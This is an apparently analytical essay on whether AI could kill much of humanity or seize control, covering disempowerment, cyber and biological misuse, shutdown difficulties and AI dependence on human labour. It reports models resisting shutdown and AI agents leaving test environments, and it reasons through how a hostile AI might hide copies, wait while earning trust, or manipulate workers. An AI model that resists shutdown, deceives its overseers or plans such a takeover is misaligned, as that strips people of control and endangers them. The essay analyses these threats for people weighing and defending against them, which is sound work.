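If AI replaces most human workers, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers gain nothing by striking if their employer doesn't need them. Without wages, people lose their power as consumers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that insists on human oversight of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and governments and other institutions face similar pressures.

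Two other things make the problem worse. Markets and states already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. Losses in one part of society also spread to others. For example, voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

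At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens. In the milder version, they stay rich through government payments or shares in AI companies but have no say in where the world is going. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. The change might look like good news early on. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete.

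The three objections barely apply to this path. There is no secret plan for anyone to discover, and the machines take over people's jobs before people lose their power to resist. Having billions of people in many countries doesn't help much if they all depend on the same kind of economy.

The argument's weak point is how long the process would take. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. Machines would have to take over physical work as well as office work to make human labor nearly worthless, and people would still have votes, courts and property while that happened. Countries that depend on oil are a partial test of whether governments neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. Several oil-rich monarchies give their citizens little say, as the argument would predict. But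 Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive for decades on revenue that doesn't come from workers. Ten years looks too short for the severe version, though people could give up a good deal of control in that time without noticing.

### Would an AI that had won kill people?

An AI that seized control outright might have no reason to leave people alive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI entirely indifferent to humans would kill them for resources, such as the energy in living things. If it enclosed the sun to collect its light, Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them could be easier than guarding against that.

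Paul Christiano disputed this in the comments. Christiano thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's eventual resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Humanity could spend a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on almost anything that anybody cared about. Because the gain would be so small, even a faint preference either way could decide whether an AI spares people or kills them.

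Soares answered that the post was about an AI with no such preference, and that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. An AI that did care about "something like humans" might also replace us with a version it liked better. A similar dispute concerns sunlight. Earth receives roughly half a billionth of the sun's output, so an AI that left Earth its sunlight would be like someone with $100 billion giving up about $45. Pessimists point out that billionaires don't give $45 to everyone who wants it, though people do spend money on saving endangered species, as optimists note.

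Christiano's own reasons for expecting deaths have more to do with conflict. AIs fighting each other might seize what people need to live, because getting ahead by a few days could decide who wins. A relatively weak AI might carry out threats to make governments back down, or kill people because it had no other way to be sure they couldn't stop it. The first AI to attempt a takeover may well be weak, so a near-term takeover could be bloodier than a later one by a far more capable system. A skeptic can reply that such an AI would also be the most likely to fail and the most dependent on human workers. That is a good reason to doubt it would win, but Redwood Research points out that failed attempts could also kill many people.

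Redwood's notes estimate a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover and, if humanity survives, that about 35% of people die on average. Together these give an expected toll of about half of humanity (25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%), although the actual toll might be almost nobody or everybody. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, had earlier put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, then lowered it to perhaps 20%. Such large changes are understandable, because nobody has data on how an AI behaves after a takeover.

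*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will most likely survive, perhaps in comfort, but with a tiny share of the available resources and no prospect of getting more. The post compares this to how people might treat a civilization of intelligent octopuses if preserving it were safe and took very few resources. One commenter considered this outcome fragile because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, while one that valued them slightly more would share some power with them.

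All these estimates are conditional on an AI takeover. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at 4%, and accepts Christiano's 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions, should put the chance of both at 2%.

### People who use AI to do harm

The dependence objection assumes that the AI is acting against people in general, so it doesn't apply when people use AI as a weapon against other people. A hostile government or a criminal gang belongs to a society that runs power stations and repairs data centers, and it normally wants that society to keep functioning.

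In the autumn of 2026, such attacks became frequent enough to alarm several governments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine software designed for testing an organization's defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The software works faster than a human attacker, searches exhaustively and learns from each failure immediately. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

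Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorized access to personal information in the first 16 days of October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They had reported 303 in September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52. These counts don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, but *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) describes the wave as AI-powered, and *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com staff, 2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. Some of the October reports may also concern older break-ins that companies had only just found.

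On December 5 the United States issued its own warning. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes largely automated campaigns that, since at least October, have targeted organizations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs the agency to use that term for artificial intelligence, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI did not name the agencies under attack or the people responsible.

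The harm in these reports is mainly break-ins and stolen data, far short of 830 million deaths. Attacks on power or water supplies could kill people, and the NCSC warned in its November *Cyber chief* announcement that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But outages are usually temporary. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. A cyberattack seems more likely to cause a catastrophe indirectly, for example by setting off a war between nuclear powers.

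Biological weapons could kill on a catastrophic scale more directly, since a disease spreads without further help from the attacker. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It also says it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hinder people trying to make them.

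Those obstacles have mattered in the past. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. Such work is difficult partly because it requires tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is not written down. AI advice might help with some of it, but people would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Few people would want to start an epidemic that might kill their own families, which makes an attempt by a government or an ordinary criminal gang unlikely. This is less reassuring about a cult that welcomes the end of the world.

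Human attackers also weaken the resilience objection. They would not have to reach remote islands or find people in shelters to cause a catastrophe, because most people live in or near towns with busy transport links. To kill 10% of humanity, a disease would have to be two to ten times as deadly overall as the 1918 influenza, which arose naturally. Modern medicine and disease surveillance make that harder, but a deliberate release in several places could make it easier.

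### Defenses, recovery and a changed claim

Skeptics can point out that defenders have AI too. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says AI helps people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Programmers working on Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. If defenders can repair most flaws before attackers use them, better AI could eventually make computers safer.

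The NCSC's November findings also support the skeptics. Attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, their automated tools were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. On that evidence, AI has so far mostly harmed organizations that neglected precautions they already knew about.

However, many organizations do neglect them, and the agency expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can let an AI agent try thousands of things and ignore its failures, while a company that gives an agent control over its network has to worry about every mistake. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. Defenders cannot count on attacks staying noisy, because the next tools may be built to hide better. In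 December the agency sounded more worried, and the title of its new post called recent progress "a major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability".

The argument from recovery is stronger. Europe lost perhaps a third of its people to the Black Death and kept its towns, farms and churches going, although its population took roughly two centuries to return to its earlier level. But the prospect of recovery only addresses fears about the long-run future of civilization. It doesn't reduce the harm to the people who die, and it doesn't apply to a permanent loss of control, which by definition nobody can reverse.

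Skeptics can fairly complain that people often change the claim in this argument. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Marcus asked how. Someone who answers with Rotterdam, hackers or a slow loss of political influence has changed the claim from "everyone dies" to "something terrible happens". The second claim is much easier to defend, and Marcus accepts a version of it. But evidence for it, such as Japan's data breaches, should not make anyone much more confident that everyone will die by 2030.

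The complaint has limits, because the smaller claim matters on its own. A 5% chance of an event that kills 830 million people amounts to about 40 million expected deaths. To dismiss that risk too, a skeptic needs to show that an AI, or people using one, could not kill a tenth of humanity. The survival of remote farmers and islanders would not show this.

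## Why not cut the power?

The simplest form of the dependence objection is that people could switch off a dangerous AI. Computing pioneer Alan Turing mentioned the idea in a 1951 radio talk. He said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people could keep it in its place "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel greatly humbled.

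The usual reply comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a passage from his book *Human Compatible* (2019) in which he imagines an AI told to fetch coffee. If it were intelligent enough, it would understand that it would fail if somebody switched it off first, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Disabling the switch would therefore become part of the job, even though nobody had given the machine a survival instinct.

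Russell allows that a capable AI might not resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot sees a 60% chance that its plan will benefit the human by 10 points and a 40% chance that it will harm the human by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (6 − 4). Waiting is worth 6, provided the human always allows a good plan and stops a bad one. So a robot that is unsure what people want, and trusts their judgment, does better to leave the off switch working. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. Waiting can also be worse than acting if the human is unreliable. It would be worth only 1 point if the human decided by tossing a coin.

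*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes making shutdown an AI's main goal. The paper acknowledges a danger that such an AI might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off.

Developers cannot reliably build either kind of AI today, so Russell's worry still applies. But an AI that has a reason to stay on may not be able to, just as most prisoners don't escape despite having strong reasons to.

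### What there is to switch off

The skeptic's best evidence is the hardware that leading AI models need. Companies install specialized chips by the hundred thousand, and these require powerful cooling. The largest AI campuses due to open in 2026 are designed to draw about a gigawatt each, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody can hide a site like that, because it needs a power contract and a substation, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment.

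The sites also have few owners. A handful of American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, own most of the world's AI chips. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States, and about 15% was in China. Two governments and perhaps a dozen companies could therefore stop most of the world's AI by having staff open circuit breakers by hand.

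An emergency can stop a data center quickly. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Firefighters cut the power to one of them, including its generators, and banks and other businesses in the region lost online services. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline. Many stayed down for weeks, and the fire destroyed a store of civil servants' files that had no backup.

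Both sites hosted much besides AI, which is why so much else stopped. The giant AI campuses do little except train and run AI models, so closing one would do less harm to banks and post offices.

Cutting a data center's grid connection would not be enough to shut it down. When a power line failed in northern Virginia in July 2024, about 60 data centers switched to their own backup supplies at once. Somebody would also have to shut off the backup generators or wait for their fuel to run out.

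A more serious difficulty is that a single copy of a model needs very little of this hardware. Companies keep the size of their best models secret, but the largest open models of 2025 had about a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Stored at one byte each, these take up a terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory and would fit in an office. It draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes, or one hundred-thousandth of the power of a gigawatt campus. A model ten times larger would need something like a full rack of newer chips, drawing over 100 kilowatts.

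The hardware argument is therefore very strong against an AI that needs a whole data center campus, for example to train its successor or run a hundred thousand copies of itself, but much weaker against a few copies that only need to survive.

### Noticing the problem

To shut down an AI, people have to notice that something is wrong, agree that it is serious, have the authority to act, and reach every copy of it. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance of success and the chances were independent, all four would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This estimate is too pessimistic in one way, because people who fail can try again, as long as the AI has not used the delay to make the next attempt harder.

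Escapes are easiest to notice inside the companies that develop AI, which can log what their models do and monitor the traffic leaving their networks. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also cites research in which some models resisted shutdown during tests. The companies' disclosures are evidence of a danger, but they also show that developers can detect at least some escapes.

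Outside evaluators could catch problems that a company misses or would rather not report. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

Governments can see much less. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. An inspector could find a gigawatt data center campus from the road but would not know whether its chips were serving customers or running something the owner had never authorized. A stray copy of an AI on one server would use too little power to be noticeable on an electricity bill.

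Businesses that use AI agents may not notice much either. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a survey in which only one in five firms already adopting AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Jackson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because errors spread before anyone understands them and operators have little slack to respond. AI agents act faster than people, and companies are adding them to such systems, so the first sign of trouble might look like an ordinary outage.

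### Agreeing that it is serious

RAND rehearsed such an emergency in 2025 in four two-hour exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. The game opened with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the game, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, and that the agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

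Participants could not settle on a response until they knew who had attacked, because the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China might mobilize against the country whose cooperation it needed most.

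The participants used the term "no-regret" for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. But isolating a few data centers is a much easier decision than stopping AI services that more than a billion people use. Officials would know that stopping those services over a false alarm would cause enormous disruption for nothing.

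*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that shutting AI down could become too damaging to be a practical option once AI is part of power grids, communications and finance. The argument fits the future better than it fits 2026. Very few people used AI chatbots before late 2022, so most of society could still manage without them, if unhappily. But every year of adoption makes a shutdown more damaging, and a government may find it hardest to cut the power when AI is most dangerous.

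Preparation could help governments agree more quickly. The United States took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. China's AI safety framework added the prevention of loss of control as a principle in 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), so the two governments at least recognize the same danger. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members facing an AI crisis.

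Governments would also have to decide in advance what counts as an emergency. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, and stresses that countries must raise the alarm early enough for joint containment to work. However, early alarms are more often false, and governments will soon ignore a hotline that is used to report every strange experiment.

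### Who may pull the plug?

A company can switch off its own model without asking anyone. This is the most direct way to shut it down, and probably the most likely to work if the company finds the problem before the AI has spread. The company may hesitate because it would lose revenue and customers, and perhaps its lead over competitors. If the model runs in another company's data center, that company can also cut the power.

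A government's powers are less clear. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future Society observes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that the US has no federal plan for what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. A 1934 US law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether a court would extend this power to an AI data center when there is no foreign enemy.

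Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted to disconnect threatened infrastructure and shut down infected machines such as robots and vehicles, but they judged the government's ability to do so poor. Nobody had a list of what to disconnect first, and the country had no detailed plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. Private companies own most of the machines, and foreign firms made many of the robots, so officials would need cooperation from businesses they have little control over. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, since an AI that controlled a machine's software might ignore a command to stop. Participants in one exercise pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the networks officials needed to coordinate the response.

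The exercises don't measure how likely such an emergency is, because RAND wrote the worldwide spread of the agents into the scenario. Also, current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. But the exercises are decent evidence that a plan is missing, since people who had done these jobs looked for one and did not find it.

Some researchers have proposed building an international "Off Switch" before a crisis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions the switch's designers would have to settle, including who should control it, when they should press it, and whether a US-only version would be worth having. Whoever controlled the switch could use it to seize power, and a misaligned AI that broke into it could turn off every AI except itself. The proposal has no detailed design yet, so it doesn't support the skeptic's argument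 much.

### Reaching every copy

The last step worries risk advocates most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei was thinking of the agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer. They did little damage, but an equally misaligned and more capable swarm might build a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

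This is a striking claim for the head of an AI company to make, and it covers March to September 2027. It is still much smaller than Coxon's claim. Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, and Amodei did not say that anyone would be unable to turn the swarm off. He expects the possible damage to grow after September 2027 if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

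Whether a shutdown would work depends largely on where the model is running. If agents control millions of hijacked computers but the model behind them still runs in its developer's data center, the developer can stop them all by switching off that model. Hijacked home computers could not easily replace the data center. A large model does not fit on one of them, and splitting it among thousands would make it very slow because the parts would have to exchange data constantly over ordinary internet connections.

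Cutting the power becomes harder if the model's weights, the file containing its parameters, are copied outside the developer's data centers. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. The new copy could run on any suitable server, including one in a country whose government might not know about it or might refuse to act. Developers can reduce this danger by limiting how fast data can leave the buildings where they keep the weights. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to strengthen the protection of weights.

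That advice comes too late for open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies or even count them. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, the four steps would have to succeed in every country where somebody had a server and a reason to keep the model running. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months, so defenders would normally have stronger AI than the one they were trying to shut down. But discovering a danger in a closed model can protect the rest of the world only until open-weight models catch up.

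Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic ways to fight an AI that had already spread around the world. One was to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that their electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many chips, while the power grid that people need might collapse. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

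Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hardly easier. The United States has some leverage over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are based there. If all 12 stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even if this worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down its copies without using the internet.

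Vermeer's third option was to release simpler AI programs that would delete the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These tools don't exist, and they might get out of control too. Vermeer concluded that no existing method was likely to be reliable against an AI that had spread worldwide.

Risk advocates can fairly cite that conclusion, but the paper assumes an AI that can already function without human maintainers, which the dependence objection denies. Vermeer also left local measures out of the analysis, and said that cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse when authorities know their targets.

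### Would a partial shutdown be enough?

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the players did nearly everything right. The AI openly went rogue, which was an unmistakable warning, and governments unplugged all the servers. But this took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. Most of the players agreed at the end that it would probably outmaneuver everyone and find a way to expand its power.

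Skeptics can reject that verdict, because it was the players' opinion about what a superintelligence would do next, and nothing in the game tested it. An AI left on a few computers would have lost the campuses where it could train a better version of itself. It could run only a few copies, and governments would now know it existed and be looking for it. So a shutdown that missed some copies could still leave the AI too weak to kill 10% of humanity.

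Gruetzemacher makes a related distinction between incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" and those in which it is "impossible". Many arguments against unplugging AI, such as that it would harm banks and hospitals, show only that regaining control would be costly. Governments would accept terrible harm to prevent a catastrophe if they believed it was coming. They could also choose which systems to stop. Some participants in every RAND exercise thought defenders would need AI of their own. That is a reason to switch off only the suspect models, if people can tell them apart from trustworthy ones.

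The effect of a partial shutdown depends heavily on how much computing power it misses. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a standard chip of 2023. If a shutdown missed 1% of that, the equivalent of 150,000 H100s would still be running. At eight chips a copy, an AI that controlled all of them could run nearly 19,000 copies, comparable to the staff of a large organization, and each copy could work on many tasks at once. An AI with a hundred eight-chip servers, which is perhaps closer to what the Washington players imagined, would have much less room to plan and experiment.

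The outcome then depends on whether the AI spreads faster than people can find it. Suppose it keeps a thousandth of its former hardware. If it could double that hardware every month, it would recover in ten months (2¹⁰ = 1,024). But if people also found and removed more than half of its copies each month, it would shrink. It could grow only by stealing or renting time on specialized chips, which wear out and whose owners would be checking them. Even if a shutdown missed some copies, it would close the gigawatt campuses, and people could keep those switched off while they searched for the rest.

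## Would an AI that killed people destroy what keeps it running?

The dependence objection has a second part that doesn't rely on anyone reaching the off switch. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took that picture literally and considered what would happen to the AI next. Its argument goes like this:

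1. AI runs on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair.
2. The chips it runs on last about five to seven years.
3. Making new chips takes a worldwide supply chain, in which a few companies dominate each step and much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them.
5. So an AI with such goals that killed everyone today would probably defeat itself.

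Many people who worry about AI takeover accept that AI depends on people to keep it running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. Cotra uses "self-sufficient" to mean AI joined to robots, factories, mines and power plants so that it could maintain and expand itself without human labor. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* likewise treats robots that can work without people as central to any plan to rule a world with no humans left. The dispute is over how much safety this gives us, which depends on what people do for AI and how long it could run without them.

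### A day without power plant workers

At a coal plant, someone has to drive the bulldozer that pushes coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor. The conveyor fills bunkers that hold enough fuel for roughly 8 to 24 hours at full output. Operators in the control room deal with a critical alarm every one to three hours.

A reader of *The Straight Dope* asked how long the electricity would last in a zombie apocalypse. Una, a power-plant engineer, expected many unattended coal plants to shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants would last until their pipelines lost pressure, in one to three days. A nuclear plant might keep going for a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric dam for days or weeks.

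The grid would fail before its most durable power plants did. Supply has to match demand at all times, so each plant that drops out puts more strain on the others. In August 2003, a fairly minor series of faults took more than 265 North American power plants offline within a few hours, even though operators were trying hard to prevent it. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours, and would be surprised if more than a few sites still had it after a week. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicted that unattended fossil-fuel plants would shut down within a day and that most diesel backup generators would last no more than one or two days.

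When Una wrote, coal supplied half of American electricity. It now supplies less than a fifth, and gas turbines and solar farms need less attention than coal plants. But even if the grid ran ten times as long as Una estimated, the power would last only ten days.

Data centers need people on site as well. Technicians maintain the pumps and fans that cool the chips. If the cooling stops, servers overheat within minutes and shut themselves down. Technicians also constantly replace broken parts. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* reports that while Meta was training a model on 16,384 chips, 419 components failed unexpectedly in 54 days, about one every three hours. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026) describes failure as a daily certainty in fleets of more than 10,000 chips.

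### How long would the chips last?

The chips would last much longer than the grid. If they fail at random and last six years on average, the middle of AI Impacts' range, the share still working after t years is exp(−t/6), or 43% after five years, 19% after ten and 4% after twenty.

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts their useful life at one to three years, relying partly on an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced a very similar claim to an anonymous social media account quoting an anonymous interviewee, who was probably being paid to sound like an expert. The data scientist David Bader told Duffy (2025), in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, that about 9% of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used for AI, fail each year. That implies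 an average life of 10.6 years.

| Average life of a chip | Still working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 19% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 6 years | 43% | 19% | 4% |
| 10.6 years | 62% | 39% | 15% |

Records of actual machines support the longer lifespans. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) wrote that Google was still running seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full utilization. The best data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) used records of 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220 (22%) failed at least once in nearly seven years. That figure somewhat understates the failure rate, because some of the GPUs were installed late. However, the failures were memory errors and lost connections, and a chip can sometimes be used again after one of these.

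Cooling made a large difference to how long the GPUs lasted. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and GPUs near the top failed more often. Goedecke reads the data as showing that over 90% of those in the coolest part of the bottom section were still working after six years. Titan's chips drew less power than today's, so modern ones may fail sooner.

The short estimates also combine wear with obsolescence. Companies replace working chips because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity, but an AI alone in the world would have no newer chips to buy and no competitors to keep up with.

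If the world's stock of AI chips were equal to 15 million H100s, the six-year estimate implies that about 535,000 would still work after twenty years, enough to run about 67,000 copies of a model that needs eight chips. The formula assumes that old chips are no more likely to fail than new ones, so the real number would probably be lower, but it could still be far more than a hostile AI needed.

But surviving chips are useful only if something can repair the machines around them. If a server stops when any of its eight chips fails, and nobody can move good chips from one broken server to another, the share of servers still running after t years would be exp(−8t/6). About 2,400 of roughly 1.9 million servers would be running after five years, and about three after ten. Software can sometimes work around a dead chip, so this is a pessimistic case for the AI. Even so, an AI that couldn't make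 physical repairs would run out of working servers long before it ran out of working chips, and it would have lost its electricity years before either.

### Replacing them

An AI that expected to run for centuries would eventually have to make chips. Planned Obsolescence lists some of the work: mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits onto them with lithography machines, and constructing new buildings and power plants. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and its biggest customer is in Taiwan. Much of the purest quartz comes from one town in North Carolina.

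Written instructions cover only part of what people need to know to make chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know some small thing, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

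The United States had a similar problem on a much smaller scale with Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. When the government wanted more of it in the 2000s, it had few records of how to make it, and nearly all the experts had left. Engineers took several years to restart production, which they did by experimenting. Cotra expects AI to get around missing know-how by experimenting too. She also expects companies to train AI on the work of experienced technicians because automating that work is profitable.

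Lee admitted not knowing enough about the semiconductor industry to have a strong view, so "decades" is a guess. But even a few years would be far too long for an AI that lost power on the first day.

### Waiting until people are unnecessary

A hostile AI that understood all this could behave well until machines were able to do the work. AI Impacts answers that the AI would first have to practice, because if it had never run a chip factory or a power grid, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with excellent hands would not solve the problem, since most people have equally capable hands and still have to learn a trade.

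AI Impacts argues that it may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it should be much easier to notice the AI practicing how to manufacture semiconductors or maintain its own electric grid.

This is a good argument against a secret plan. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* describes an AI that governs one country through human puppets, fills it with robots that build more robots, and then attacks everyone else. The post concedes that chip factories would be the main difficulty, that the robot economy would need to grow to about the size of the world economy, and that other countries might discover the buildup and strike before it was finished.

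The objection that an AI would destroy what keeps it running is much weaker if people automate the supply chain themselves. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can handle it, since demand for chips is outrunning supply. AI Impacts says that asking an AI to show it can rebuild itself from scratch would be obviously dangerous, but nobody would have to ask for that. One company would ask for a factory that needs no night shift, and another for a mine without miners. Each step would look like ordinary business, so together they could test whether AI can sustain itself without people, and nobody watching would be alarmed.

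Waiting is risky for the AI, because people might discover its real goals, replace it with a newer model, or build a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 90% chance of getting through each year undisturbed, and so a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If attacking now gave it a 20% chance of surviving in the long run, it would do better to wait ten years, provided that victory was then nearly certain. If it had only a 70% chance of getting through each year, its chance of lasting ten years would be about 3%, and it would do better to attack at once. An AI's dependence on people is therefore less likely to delay an attack if the AI expects to be replaced soon than if it is secure.

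*Extinction Attacks*, an essay on the choices open to a hostile superintelligence, describes several things the AI could do while keeping the option of attacking later. It could bargain with people, pursue its goals quietly on a small scale, or spend decades earning trust while people gave it more and more authority.

### Keeping the workers

The AI could also let the people it needs live. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might enslave them or persuade them perfectly, but thinks this would be hard, because these workers live all over the world and would all have to cooperate. Persuading a small group that the AI had chosen would be much easier.

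That seems right about slavery and persuasion, but most of these people already cooperate for wages. A miner in Chile can dig up copper for a data center without believing in artificial intelligence or ever learning who bought the copper. An author in Live Science joked that people already spend all their waking hours building server farms, adding chip-making capacity and mining rare earths, so a superintelligence would be foolish to get rid of them. According to The Spectator's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares's book also allows that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first and might have to manipulate them.

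An AI that took power this way would have a strong reason to keep the economy running and most people alive. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly have firm control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. People would then have lost control, but few would die, at least for as long as the AI needed the workers.

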